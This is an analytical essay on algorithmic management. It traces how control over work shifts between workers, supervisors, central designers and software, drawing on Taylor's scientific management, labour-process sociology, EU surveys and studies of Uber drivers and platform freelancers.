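# Algorithmic Management and the Concentration of Control: What Workplaces Show and What Advanced AI Would Change

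## What algorithmic management is and what it means for control to shift

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do, fully or partly, what managers used to do: assign tasks, schedule shifts, monitor and evaluate work, set pay and discipline people. The software may use AI or simply follow a set of rules. It may make decisions itself or only recommend them to a manager. The practice is most familiar from platforms such as Uber, whose apps match customers with workers and set the terms of the work, but shops, factories and offices use it too.

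People argue about algorithmic management largely because it seems to shift control. Workers who once chose how to do a job now follow instructions on a screen, and supervisors are given rotas they used to write themselves. It is less clear who gained the control they lost, and the question becomes more urgent as AI can do more of a manager's job.

### One delivery shift

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a courier is delivering restaurant meals by bicycle on a Friday evening. At 18:40 the courier's phone shows an offer of €5.20 to pick up a meal two streets away and deliver it three kilometres further on, with forty seconds to accept. In a restaurant with its own riders, a dispatcher would have chosen who took the order, perhaps by calling out to whoever stood nearest the door. Here a program has ranked the couriers in the area by factors such as distance and past record, and sent the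 offer to the one at the top.

A program also sets the €5.20. Its formula may include the distance, the time of day and the number of couriers online, but the courier sees only the total and has nobody to negotiate with. The courier can accept or decline the offer, and the platform may record a refusal.

Once the courier accepts the order, the phone tracks the courier's location. The customer watches a dot on a map, and the company gets a log of speed, stops and detours. If the kitchen is behind and the courier waits eleven minutes for the food, the log shows a late delivery, but it shows the reason only if somebody at the company thought to include a field for it.

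After the drop-off, the customer gives the courier four stars out of five. This rating takes the place of a supervisor's appraisal, and it lowers the courier's average from 4.7 to 4.6. On Sunday the courier opens the app and finds the busy evening slots closed, because a rule restricts every account with an average below 4.65. A conventional firm would treat this as a disciplinary step and probably hold a meeting, whereas the platform changes an account setting and provides a form for appeals.

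No manager took part in any of this that evening, but people had earlier chosen the ranking criteria, approved the pay formula, and set the threshold at 4.65 rather than, say, 4.5. These people are the system designers: the engineers, data scientists, executives and software vendors who decide what a management system measures and rewards. They are easy to overlook because the courier never meets them.

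### From Uber to the ordinary firm

Min Kyung Lee, Daniel Kusbit, Evan Metsky and Laura Dabbish coined the term "algorithmic management" in 2015 in *Working with Machines*, a study of the software that assigned passengers to Uber and Lyft drivers, adjusted prices and evaluated the drivers' performance. Their definition covered the algorithms that take on managerial functions and the "surrounding institutional devices that support algorithms in practice". The second part deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a star rating affects a courier only when a company attaches a rule to it, and that rule is a policy that people wrote.

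Manufacturers were directing work by computer in the 1970s, before the practice was called algorithmic management. After 2015 researchers began to apply the term well beyond ride-hailing, for example to fast-food restaurants and grocery stores where software schedules shifts and assigns the fastest employees to peak times. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the labour-law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) describe much the same functions in conventional employment as in the courier example: algorithms allocate tasks, set shifts, assess performance, influence pay and recommend disciplinary measures. The software has less control over pay and discipline than it would on a platform, because a manager still stands between its output and the worker. Even so, Aloisi and De Stefano argue that these tools can extend managers' powers well beyond what older forms of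 supervision could sustain. Software can log the work of far more people at once than a supervisor on foot can watch.

The most recent European figures on the use of algorithmic management (AM) come from a Flash Eurobarometer, an opinion poll that the European Commission published on 14 October 2026. It covered small and medium-sized enterprises, which under EU rules have fewer than 250 employees, and mid-caps, the next size up. According to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), 42% of these firms use "AI and AM" and another 21% plan to.

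The survey question combined algorithmic management with AI of every kind, so the 42% doesn't measure algorithmic management alone. The breakdown by use helps a little. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that, among firms that already have the tools, 47% use them for customer service, 36% for monitoring performance and productivity, and 30% for logistics, planning and staff scheduling. A chatbot that answers customers doesn't manage workers. If 36% of the 42% monitor performance, that is about 15% of all the firms surveyed, and the same calculation for planning and scheduling gives about 13%. Some firms do both, so between 15% and 28% do at least one. This range is rough, because "logistics" includes the movement of goods and the survey leaves out the largest companies.

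Most of the companies (90%) say that people make the decisions, and EUbusiness puts fully automated decisions at only 2%. Some 49% do not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff. This is consistent with the 42%, because a firm can run a customer chatbot without using AI to manage its staff. The 90% is harder to interpret because the survey's definition of algorithmic management includes tools that only make recommendations, and a manager who approves every recommendation unread would still count as a person making the decision.

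*Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026), from Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, draws on workers' answers to the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, a face-to-face survey of more than 36,600 people in 35 countries. It counts workers who report that a computer program carries out a given management task to some or a large extent. This measures algorithmic management more directly than a question about AI in general, but workers can only report software they know about. If a supervisor reads out a rota that a program wrote, staff may well think the supervisor wrote it. An OECD survey of employers covers only management software.

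Employers and workers also differ on the effects. Three quarters of the companies in the Eurobarometer expect AI and algorithmic management to improve job quality. The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) reports largely positive experiences among workers who use AI tools, but adds that monitoring and management technologies can increase stress. Surveys that treat "AI at work" as one category blur the difference between using an AI tool and being monitored by one. Aloisi and De Stefano also cite Eurofound research that links algorithmic performance monitoring to job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. This association doesn't establish that monitoring causes these problems, because employers may introduce it in jobs that were already stressful.

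### Discretion, information and authority

"Control" is too broad to describe what the courier lost or what the 90% of companies say their managers have kept, so the discussion below relies mainly on four narrower terms.

Discretion is the range of choices a person can make in their work without permission or penalty. A shop assistant who may refund up to €50 on the spot has discretion over small refunds. If each refund starts to lower a score that determines the assistant's hours next month, the assistant has less discretion, even though the rules still allow the same refunds.

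Information power is the advantage of knowing what others need to know and deciding how much of it they see. For example, a hospital rota manager may know that Saturday is two nurses short. Without giving an order or breaking a rule, the manager can ask for volunteers and not mention the shortage. The shift may then fill at the normal rate, although the nurses could have held out for a higher one if they had known.

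Formal authority is the recognised right to decide. A store manager has formal authority over dismissals if the company requires their signature on each one, however those decisions are made in practice.

Real authority is effective control over what is decided, and it usually lies with whoever has the relevant information. Suppose a bank's head office sends a branch manager a list of staff ranked by performance, with the bottom two marked for dismissal. The manager has an afternoon to respond and can't see the data behind the ranking. Refusing would mean disputing a number without knowing where it came from, so the manager signs. The manager still had the formal right to decide, but the people who designed the ranking effectively made the decision. But a manager who knows that one of the two spent the spring training new colleagues has information the ranking lacks, and so has a good chance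 of overturning the result.

The Eurobarometer's 90% figure measures formal authority. It shows that most of these companies regard a person as the one who decides. To learn who has real authority, a researcher would need to know how often managers depart from the software's recommendation, what information they have when they do, and what consequences they face.

### Where control can go

Control can shift from workers to management, from supervisors to the owners and system designers at the centre of an organisation, or from humans to the systems themselves. Arguments about algorithmic management often treat these shifts as one, for example by assuming that any control a courier loses must pass to the system.

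Before they joined the delivery platform, six restaurants in the courier's neighbourhood each had a few riders and a dispatcher. The riders knew which kitchen was slow and which stairwell was locked after nine. They chose their own routes, and a tired rider could talk their dispatcher out of one last trip across the river. Dispatchers had favourites, but they also forgave late deliveries on wet nights.

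The riders now get offers one at a time, at a price they cannot negotiate, and a refusal may count against them. Discretion has moved from workers to management. A single ranking formula, which perhaps a dozen people in another city maintain, has also replaced the six dispatchers, who each had their own habits. This second change moved control from supervisors to the centre, and it would have happened even if the riders had kept all their freedom.

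One of those dozen people, an executive, complains on Tuesday that deliveries to the outer districts are slow. Another, an engineer, gives distance more weight in the ranking, tries the change on a tenth of the orders, sees delivery times fall and extends it to the whole country on Thursday. On Friday every courier gets a slightly different run of offers. The executive knew what result to ask for, the engineer knew which number to change, and both could check whether it worked. The dozen people have more control over meal deliveries than anyone in the neighbourhood ever had, and they have lost none of it to the software. This is power concentration, the gathering of control in a small group of humans.

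Handing over the execution of a policy differs from losing control of the policy. Most road junctions have no police officer, but a city still controls its traffic as long as its engineers set the timings of the lights and can reset them. Likewise, the fact that no human chose the offer of 18:40 does not by itself mean that humans have given up that choice.

Control would pass from the people at the centre to the system only with further changes. Suppose the company replaces its formula with a model that learns from past deliveries how to complete the most orders per hour. The designers still choose the target, but they can no longer say why one courier has dropped down the list. Later the model also begins to recommend pay rates and account thresholds, and most of the figures the executives use to judge it come from its own output. The executives still have the right to change anything they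 like, but they lack independent information about what to change, so they are in roughly the same position as the bank's branch manager.

Control can shift to a system by degrees, and further in some respects than in others. People may be able to do some of the following but not the rest: predict what the system will do, find out why it did something, change it, and manage without it. For example, a company's engineers may be able to rewrite the ranking in a day, but the company may be unable to run a Friday night without it because the dispatchers who could have done so left years ago.

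Control does not always move away from the people who have the least of it. Defenders of algorithmic management point out that human bosses can be capricious, and that software may bring some transparency and fairness to parts of the labour market that had little of either. A rider whom the old dispatcher disliked may get more trips when a formula assigns them. In that case the supervisor has lost discretion and the worker is better off, though the worker may have no more discretion than before. An AI system could also conceivably take over pricing and expansion plans from a company's executives while the couriers' evenings stay the same.

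Claims about different groups losing control therefore need different evidence. Interviews with couriers can show what couriers lost, and a survey of middle managers can show what supervisors lost. But both groups are badly placed to see whether a platform's executives still understand and direct their own system.

The shift of control from humans to systems matters most for the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment. In this hypothesis, humans lose influence over the economy, culture and states step by step as AI replaces their participation, without a sudden takeover. Workplaces are a natural place to look for early signs of this, as long as we distinguish control gained by managers from control gained by the systems they use.

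## How scientific management moved knowledge from workers to planners

Employers were taking decisions away from workers long before they had software to do it. The best-known method was scientific management, developed by the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor. Under his system, managers study each task, fix one way of doing it and move the planning from the workers to a separate office. Taylor explained the system in two books, *Shop Management* (1903) and *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911). Some researchers now call algorithmic management "digital Taylorism", which makes Taylor's books a useful comparison, although employers adopted only part of the system they describe.

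### What the machinists knew

Taylor joined the machine shop of the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia in 1878 and soon became boss of the lathe operators. The machinists, who were paid by the piece, had agreed among themselves how fast to do each job, and they told every newcomer how much to produce. Taylor estimated that they held output to about a third of a good day's work.

The machinists had a sound reason to hold back their output. Employers had a fixed idea of what a worker should earn in a day, so when piece workers sped up and earned more, employers cut the price per piece, leaving them working harder for the same money. Taylor fought the machinists for about three years by firing people, cutting rates and bringing in untrained replacements. The machinists broke machines and blamed the damage on his orders. When friends among them asked him in private whether they should speed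 up, Taylor admitted that in their place he would resist too.

The machinists had information power because they knew how long a job really took and the company didn't. Taylor estimated that the men in the shop together knew at least ten times as much as their foreman. He concluded that the main obstacle was management's ignorance of what made a proper day's work, and the company's president agreed to pay for a study of how long jobs took.

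### From the stopwatch to the instruction card

For a simple trade, the procedure in *The Principles of Scientific Management* starts with ten or fifteen workers who are especially good at the job, preferably from different firms and parts of the country. An observer records each worker's elementary movements, times them with a stopwatch and picks the quickest way of making each one. The observer then removes the useless movements and joins the quickest into a single sequence, which becomes the standard method. Everybody must follow it until somebody finds a faster one. Tools go through the same process.

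Scientific management started from what good workers already did. Taylor openly described the managers' new task as "gathering together all of the traditional knowledge" of the trades and turning it into rules and formulas. Some of that knowledge was tacit, meaning that workers used it but could not easily write it down or pass it on. For example, a manager with a stopwatch could record that a machinist paused for four seconds without learning what the machinist was listening for.

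In metal cutting, however, much of the knowledge was new. A machinist has to choose how fast to run the machine and how far to advance the tool with each turn. Taylor and several colleagues found that the best choices depended on twelve variables, including the hardness of the metal and the shape of the tool. They spent 26 years on the problem and recorded 30,000 to 50,000 experiments. A good mathematician needed two to six hours to solve the resulting formulas for one job, usually longer than the job itself took. The team then built the formulas into a slide rule that gave the answer in under half a minute, and the person using it didn't have to understand the mathematics.

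Taylor claimed that someone using this slide rule on an unfamiliar machine worked two and a half to nine times as fast as a mechanic who had made the same parts for over ten years. Even if the figure is generous, it suggests that planners did more than take what workers knew. The machinists lost their discretion over speeds, but the planners had learned things about cutting steel that no machinist had known.

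The planning office wrote its conclusions on an instruction card. According to *Shop Management*, the card listed which drawing and tools to use, where to start each cut, how deep to cut, what speed to run at, how long each operation should take and what the job would pay. Managers then chose workers who suited the task and trained them in the method. Workers who finished correctly and on time earned a bonus, which Taylor put at 30% to 100% of ordinary wages.

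The office also needed information back from the workers. They wrote up each job on a time card, and to get them to do this properly, Taylor put their pay on the same card. The office would not enter the pay until the worker had filled in everything else.

At the Bethlehem Steel Company in Pennsylvania, Taylor applied the system to about 600 yard labourers. Each morning, every labourer took two slips of paper from their pigeonhole. One showed which tools to collect and where to start, and the other showed what they had done and earned the day before. Many couldn't read English, but they all knew that a yellow slip meant they had missed their target and would have to move to other work if they didn't improve. The courier's falling average serves much the same purpose.

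### Schmidt and the pig iron

Taylor's favourite example also came from Bethlehem. A gang of about 75 labourers was loading pig iron, crude iron cast in bars of about 92 pounds, onto railway wagons. Each man loaded an average of 12.5 long tons a day (a long ton is 2,240 pounds) and earned $1.15 a day. Taylor calculated that a first-class loader should manage 47 or 48 tons.

In Taylor's account, the managers watched the gang for several days, looked into the characters of four candidates and chose a man the book calls Schmidt. They offered him $1.85 a day to do exactly as he was told. A supervisor with a watch told him when to lift, when to walk and when to sit down, and by half past five he had loaded 47.5 tons. Taylor wrote that Schmidt kept up this pace for three years.

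| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tons loaded per day | 12.5 | 47.5 | +280% |
| Pay per day | $1.15 | $1.85 | +61% |
| Pay per ton | 9.2 cents | 3.9 cents | −58% |

At the old pay per ton, Schmidt would have earned $4.37. Taylor defended paying him less by arguing that the company had to pay planners and supervisors, that better methods accounted for much of the extra output, and that the company deserved a share of the gain.

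According to Taylor, the science lay in prescribing when workers rested. Someone handling 92-pound bars could carry a load for only 43% of the day, and would be exhausted by noon unless ordered to rest. Taylor also conceded that only about one in eight of the gang, perhaps nine of the 75, could keep up the new pace that he called a "proper day's work."

In *Taylor's Pig-Tale* (1974), Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni checked the story against the original 1899 report by James Gillespie and Hartley Wolle, the two Bethlehem employees who ran the trial. Gillespie and Wolle had ten strong loaders fill a wagon at top speed and scaled the result up to about 75 tons per person per day. They then took off 40% for rest and delays, a figure not derived from any law of fatigue, which gave 45 tons. Some of the labourers refused to work on the new terms and lost their jobs. Schmidt was a real person named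 Henry Noll, but he was one of the few who kept up the pace, not the first of many carefully selected workers. In *Frederick W. Taylor's 1899 pig iron observations* (2000), Wrege and Hodgetts went back to the primary sources again and judged the anecdote erroneous.

The correction matters because Taylor offered measurement as a replacement for bargaining, on the grounds that there was nothing to argue about if science fixed the day's work. But if somebody chose to deduct 40% rather than 50%, just as somebody chose the courier's 4.65 threshold, that person was deciding how hard people would work for their money.

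Taylor also insisted that anyone suited to loading iron was too stupid to understand the science behind it. This is hard to reconcile with the same book's description of Schmidt, a labourer who had bought a plot of land while earning $1.15 a day and was building a house on it before and after work.

### What the foremen lost

Taylor's system took at least as much from supervisors as from workers, though most later discussion of Taylor concerns the workers. Foremen in late nineteenth-century factories hired and fired, organised materials, directed the machines and recorded costs. The historian Daniel Nelson describes their domain as a "largely autonomous empire" in *Industrial Engineering and the Industrial Enterprise, 1890-1940* (1995).

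Taylor wanted to divide the foreman's job among eight people, an arrangement called functional foremanship. Four worked in the planning office: one set the order and route of the work, one wrote the instruction cards, one handled times and costs, and one dealt with discipline. The other four worked on the shop floor, where they prepared jobs, supervised machine speeds, inspected quality and looked after repairs. Taylor wrote in *Shop Management* that "all possible brain work should be removed from the shop", and this applied to foremen as well as machinists. A gang boss had to learn to obey the planning office even when he was convinced he knew a much better way.

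Part of the appeal was cost. Taylor thought good all-round foremen were almost impossible to find, whereas a company could train someone for one narrow function in six to eighteen months. Narrower jobs also made workers easier to find and train. By the time Taylor left Bethlehem, about 95% of the rough-cutting machine operators on the bonus system were former labourers rather than trained machinists. Although the job now required less skill, it was a step up for these labourers and paid them more.

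Even the general manager, who kept formal authority over everything, depended on clerks to decide which results deserved attention. Taylor held that the planning office should run the works so fully that the manager could be away for a month without trouble. Under his "exception principle," an assistant would go through condensed reports and point out only the unusually good and bad results, leaving the manager free to think about policy.

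Few companies went this far. Between 1901 and 1915, Taylor's close associates worked in nearly 200 American businesses, most of them factories. Nelson found from surviving records that they spent most of their time on machines, materials, schedules and record-keeping. In a third of the factories, their work caused so much controversy that they never carried out time studies. At least half the factories' employees were more or less onlookers. Few firms adopted functional foremanship, and fewer still tried to replace skilled operators' expertise with a system.

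Supervisors, however, lost much of their discretion because they now had to follow policies from the central office. In these factories, control moved more consistently from supervisors to the central office than from workers to management. But Nelson's figures cover Taylor's own circle, and other consultants soon sold narrower versions of the system. Harrington Emerson, who had more than 200 clients between 1907 and 1925, concentrated on time studies and incentive pay, the parts that affected workers most directly.

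### A strike, a congressional inquiry and a visit to 35 shops

*The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) states that nobody working under scientific management had ever gone on strike, although it warns that managers who introduced the system too quickly had sometimes provoked strikes. In August of that year, moulders walked out of the Watertown Arsenal, a US Army factory in Massachusetts, after it dismissed one of them for refusing to be timed with a stopwatch. They went back within about a week, but because their employer was the federal government, their union could take the matter to Congress.

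A special committee of the House of Representatives held months of hearings on the Taylor system and questioned Taylor at length in January 1912. It recommended no immediate legislation, but from 1915 Congress attached a ban on stopwatch timing and bonus pay to army funding, and it kept renewing the ban until the late 1940s. Nelson traces the Watertown strike and others like it to managers who couldn't resist using time study to cut costs quickly, which was what the Midvale machinists had feared.

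The economist Robert Hoxie studied how scientific management worked in practice for the US Commission on Industrial Relations, visiting 35 shops with one adviser sympathetic to employers and another from the unions. He reported in *Scientific Management and Labor* (1915) that none of the shops ran Taylor's complete system. Managers often adopted timing and incentive pay but neglected the careful selection and training that were supposed to come with them. Timing required many judgements, including which worker to time, how many readings to take and how much to allow for rest. Hoxie also thought that the system weakened skilled workers' bargaining position, because an employer who had their knowledge on file needed them less.

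### Whether planning is the source of control

Harry Braverman, who had worked for years as a coppersmith and in other metal trades, made this last point into a general theory in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers gain control by separating the planning of work from its execution. They first collect what workers know, so that the job no longer depends on any particular worker's skill. Then they concentrate the planning in an office, where they can use their monopoly of knowledge to dictate each step and hire lower-paid people to carry it out.

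Braverman's modern example was the numerically controlled machine tool, which follows a program that someone in an office can write, leaving the machinist to load the metal and watch. Taylor's remarks about cheaper workers fit Braverman's theory very well, but Nelson's findings fit it less well because so few firms tried to do without skilled operators. However, the tendency Braverman described continued for decades after Nelson's records end.

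People on closely planned jobs keep finding room for choice, which is a harder problem for Braverman. The sociologist Michael Burawoy spent ten months in 1974 and 1975 as a machine operator in an engine plant near Chicago and described the work in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979). Engineers had set a rate for each job, and the operators treated beating it as a game they called "making out". They adapted tools, stayed on good terms with the people who handed out equipment and saved up finished pieces for bad days. They took care not to report more than 140% of the standard rate, in case management tightened it.

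Almost a century after Taylor's quarrel at Midvale, machinists were still hiding how fast they could work. But Burawoy's main point was that the game produced consent. It made dull work absorbing, and operators who tried hard to win came to accept its rules, including management's right to set the rates. On this account, the discretion that planning fails to remove can strengthen an employer's control.

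Richard Edwards's *Contested Terrain* (1979) treats planning as one part of control. An employer has to direct the work, evaluate it, and reward or discipline the people who do it. Under simple control, a boss does all this in person. Under technical control, machinery such as an assembly line sets the pace. Bureaucratic control works through written rules, job grades and promotion ladders. Edwards saw Taylor's system as an experiment that employers largely failed to carry through, partly because workers resisted it. Each later method had its own weakness. On an assembly line, for example, a small group could stop the whole factory. Kellogg, Valentine and Christin later based their account of algorithmic control on Edwards's three tasks.

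Shoshana Zuboff found that new technology could narrow the gap between planners and doers, which Braverman had assumed it would widen. *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) drew on several workplaces, including pulp mills that were moving to computer control. Operators who had judged pulp by its feel and smell now watched screens in a control room, and at first many of them felt that they had lost touch with the work. But the computers also produced data about the process they automated, an effect Zuboff called "informating". Operators who learned to interpret the data could see how the whole mill worked, and some began to make decisions that managers had previously made.

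Managers were often reluctant to share the data with operators, because that meant sharing their authority. Zuboff's evidence supports Braverman on what managers tend to want, but contradicts the view that the technology leaves them no alternative. The same sensors can feed a screen that operators use to run the plant or a report that managers use to rank the operators.

### When a central office protected workers

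Workers were not necessarily better off when control stayed local. In *Employing Bureaucracy* (1985), the historian Sanford Jacoby describes how American foremen used their power before companies had personnel departments. They picked workers from the crowd at the factory gate, often favoured relatives or people of their own nationality, and sometimes took bribes. They could dismiss someone on the spot and pay two people differently for the same job.

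Personnel departments took many of these decisions away from foremen. A central office hired people, kept records, set pay scales and asked foremen to justify dismissals. This was centralisation, the movement of decisions from many local people to a few people, or one system, at the centre of an organisation. Foremen complained that it undermined discipline, but it also meant that they needed somebody else's agreement to dismiss a worker they disliked.

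Jacoby found that these departments grew quickly during the First World War, when labour was scarce, and again after 1933, when unions were gaining strength with government support, rather than steadily as managers discovered their advantages. When the pressure eased in the 1920s, many companies let foremen take back some of their old powers. Workers seem to have benefited from central rules mainly when they had enough power to influence the rules and make the company keep them. A rule against arbitrary dismissal gives a worker grounds for an appeal, while a rule that closes an account rated below 4.65 does not, though both take discretion from a supervisor.

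### Whether the factory is the right comparison

The sociologists David Stark and Pieter Vanden Broeck argue in *Principles of Algorithmic Management* (2024) that the comparison with Taylor misses what is new. In their account, scientific management supervised employees inside a factory in the name of efficiency, while a platform has to manage people and property outside the firm, such as drivers with their own cars and customers with their own opinions. The platform "co-opts" them, drawing them into its operations without employing them.

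In a factory, an inspector reports to a chief inspector, who reports to someone else. A customer who gives a courier four stars reports to no one and may not know that the rating affects the courier's shifts. The platform still gets its evaluation and can attribute it to the customer. Stark and Vanden Broeck call this kind of accountability "twisted", in contrast to the vertical chain of command in a factory.

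Part of the disagreement is about what "algorithmic management" covers. Stark and Vanden Broeck use the term for the steering of all sorts of users, including Spotify listeners and farmers whose tractors send soil data to the manufacturer. If it covers only software that does a manager's job, the factory remains a useful comparison, and they themselves place Amazon's distribution centres under scientific management. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how much discretion people have in either setting. They do, however, identify customer ratings of workers, which Taylor's system lacked.

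*The Ghost of Middle Management* (Janet Vertesi and Diana Enriquez, 2025) traces platforms to a different origin, the decline of middle management. American firms had 18 administrators per 100 workers in 1929 and 30 by 1970. In the 1990s investors pressed companies to cut middle managers, and those who remained had to coordinate with colleagues and solve problems without waiting for instructions. Researchers call such firms "post-bureaucratic". The paper describes platforms as the extreme case because they never had middle managers. Software took over the parts of the manager's job that are easy to calculate, such as assigning trips, and workers do the rest without pay.

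Drivers who get their work through apps do much that a manager would handle in a conventional firm. In 2019 interviews with 40 people who drove for Uber, Lyft and Amazon Flex, Amazon's delivery app, one driver described building elaborate spreadsheets to work out when to drive. Another spent four or five hours every morning waiting for the app to release blocks of work. Drivers took screenshots to prove deliveries in places with no signal, and they trained each other in online groups because they found the company's videos useless.

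Forty interviews can show that drivers do such work, but not how much of it a human manager would have spared them. Self-employed taxi drivers have also always had to decide when and where to work. Still, Vertesi and Enriquez point to a real difference from Taylor, who wanted more administrators. *Shop Management* reports that well-run engineering works had one non-production employee for every six or seven production workers, while a notoriously bad one had one for every eleven. Taylor's machinist had eight bosses, and if a job needed special directions, the instruction card named the person who would give them. A driver who finds a bridge washed out has to choose another route alone, and the app may still record the delivery as late.

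## How platforms gather information and withhold it

Taylor's planning office had to hold back workers' pay to get them to fill in their time cards. A ride-hail company doesn't need to do this, because the driver's phone reports the car's position and every offer the driver accepts or refuses. The company also collects passengers' requests, payments and ratings. It decides how much of this information drivers see, which gives it a great deal of power over them.

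### One Uber trip in 2015

Rosenblat and Stark (2016) described this arrangement from the driver's perspective in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*. Between December 2014 and September 2015, they followed five online forums for Uber drivers. They collected about 1,350 items, including posts and emails from Uber's support staff, and interviewed seven drivers at length. Drivers who post on forums may have stronger opinions or worse experiences than others, so the study can't show how common any complaint was. It is better evidence of how the app worked, since the same features could affect any driver.

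An ordinary trip at that time went roughly as follows.

| Stage | What Uber had | What the driver saw | What the driver had to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to wait | Requests and cars across the city | A map of areas with higher fares, and messages about demand | Whether the higher fares would last until they got there |
| Getting an offer | The pick-up point and the destination | A request, with about 15 seconds to answer | How long the trip was and what it would pay |
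| Refusing an offer | A full record of refusals and cancellations | A weekly performance report | How much one more refusal would matter |
| Driving | The exact route | The road | Whether the passenger would dispute the route |
| Getting a rating | Passengers' ratings | An average of the last 500 rated trips | Why the average had fallen |
| Losing access | The reason for the decision | A notice, and standard replies from support staff | What had gone wrong and how to put it right |

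Drivers cared about the hidden destination because short trips could lose them money. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare was $5. Uber kept a $1 fee and at least 20% of the remaining $4, so the driver got at most $3.20 before paying for fuel. A driver from Raleigh, North Carolina, complained of driving 15 minutes to take a passenger half a mile. Uber expected drivers to accept 80% or 90% of requests, so they couldn't turn down every doubtful one. In San Francisco, it also wanted them to cancel no more than about 5%, so they couldn't often back out after accepting.

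Surge pricing temporarily raised fares in areas where passengers outnumbered available cars. Uber set the surge by the passenger's location, so a driver waiting where fares were 3.5 times the normal rate might get a request from the next area at 1.5 times. A trip that normally cost $10 would then bring in $15 instead of $35. Sometimes so many drivers headed for a surge that it had ended by the time they arrived. Holding out for higher fares was also risky. Uber's support staff warned one driver that they could lose their account if there were further complaints about them cancelling ordinary trips to wait for a surge.

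Uber also sent messages urging drivers to start or continue working. It described predicted demand in much the same words as measured demand. One driver asked why Uber had announced the biggest night of the year when business was so slow, and support staff replied that the prediction relied on previous years and could never be completely accurate. This confusion came mostly from bad interface design. Uber could have labelled its forecasts as forecasts without revealing anything valuable, although the vagueness probably helped keep drivers on the road.

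Uber offered some drivers a guaranteed hourly rate, typically on condition that they accepted 90% of requests, stayed online for at least 50 minutes of every hour and completed at least one trip an hour. It didn't disclose how it chose these drivers. Those who took the offer got more predictable pay but gave up much of their discretion over when to work and which trips to take.

### Ratings without a known standard

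Uber drivers knew that passengers rated them and that an average below about 4.6 put them at risk. *The Invisible Cage* (Rahman, 2021) studied freelancers who knew much less about their scores on an online platform where clients hire people for individual projects. Rahman spent more than three years interviewing them, collecting documents and observing the platform as a registered user.

The platform started with a transparent rating system. According to the Marxist Sociology Blog's *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (2021), Rahman's summary of the research, nearly all the freelancers had close to five stars, so the ratings hardly helped clients choose between them. The platform then switched to an algorithm with secret criteria. After a project, one freelancer's score went up, another's went down although nothing seemed to have gone wrong, and a third's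 stayed the same. Even the most successful freelancers couldn't work out the formula, and the platform offered no way to appeal or to learn more.

A known standard limits what an employer can demand. Burawoy's machine operators knew the rate for each job, so each could decide how far to exceed it, and together they could agree on a safe limit. A freelancer who doesn't know what counts can't tell when it is safe to stop, because a slow reply, a small project or an awkward client might each affect the score. Comparing notes also helps less, since the formula may have changed or may treat other freelancers differently. Rahman (2019), in the doctoral dissertation *Invisible cages*, calls the result "superstitious reactivity", meaning that people change their behaviour without being able to check whether it makes a difference.

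Some freelancers experimented to raise their scores, while others used the platform less to protect theirs. Their choices depended on how successful they were, how much they needed the platform for work and whether their scores had already fallen. Some who depended on the platform and saw their scores fall tried to persuade clients to deal with them privately, which could get their accounts suspended.

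Secrecy also made the ratings less useful for directing people's work. A company that wants faster replies can announce that it scores reply times, but freelancers who don't know what is scored can't work toward it. The platform also earned nothing from deals that clients and freelancers made elsewhere. But it gained control over which freelancers clients noticed, because it could now rank people who had all looked equally good.

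### The passenger's fare

When Uber first came to the UK, it charged passengers by time and distance and kept a fixed share of the fare, 20% at first and later 25%. In February 2023 it announced dynamic pricing in London, and the rest of the country followed by that summer. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary independently, according to the place, the time, the likelihood of a cancellation and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. Drivers see what they will earn before they accept a trip, but Uber took the passenger's fare out of their weekly reports and bars them from asking passengers what they paid.

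A driver therefore can't work out Uber's share from the pay for a trip. When Uber took a fixed 25%, a driver who earned £15 knew that the passenger had paid £20. Under dynamic pricing, the passenger might have paid £20, £30 or £14, so Uber might have kept 25%, kept half or lost £1. One driver who asked found that a passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. Uber had kept half, but its share now changes from trip to trip, so the driver could infer little about the next one.

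*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) got around the problem by using Uber's own records. UK data protection law lets people request the personal data a company holds on them. Drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that supports gig workers, to request and receive their data. Each driver's data typically came in 40 to 45 files with no trip ID, so the researchers had to match payments to trips by time. The resulting dataset covers more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. A workshop with 15 drivers helped the researchers decide what to measure.

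They calculated hourly pay in two ways. One counts all the time a driver is logged in and available, as an employment tribunal had done, and the other counts only the time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one, as Uber does. The pay figures below compare the years before and after dynamic pricing was introduced, and are adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance.

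| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Pay per hour, leaving out waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% | none |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% | +4 points |

The difference between the first two rows comes from waiting time. Dividing one hourly rate by the other suggests drivers were busy for about 60% of their logged-in time before the change and 53% after. Longer waits therefore account for most of the fall in pay. Dynamic pricing may have contributed to the longer waits, but so may the many new drivers workshop participants complained about. Binns and colleagues say their method can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay from other changes at the time.

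The evidence on Uber's share of fares is more direct. Uber had said that its share remained stable, and the mean did stay at 25%. But its share of individual fares now ranged from below zero to more than half, and tended to be larger when the fare was higher. Because the mean gives every trip equal weight, it can understate Uber's share of the total passengers pay. Suppose three passengers pay £10, £20 and £60, and Uber keeps 10%, 25% and 40% of those fares. Its mean share is 25%, but it has kept a third of the money, £30 out of £90.

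Binns and colleagues found that what Uber kept for each hour a driver spent on a trip, before its other costs, rose from £8.47 to £11.70, or 38%. This comparison probably overstates the effect of dynamic pricing. The earlier period, from January 2020 to February 2022, includes much of the pandemic and a year in which Uber's commission was still 20%. The researchers couldn't use the following year because the data Uber supplied no longer included the passenger's fare.

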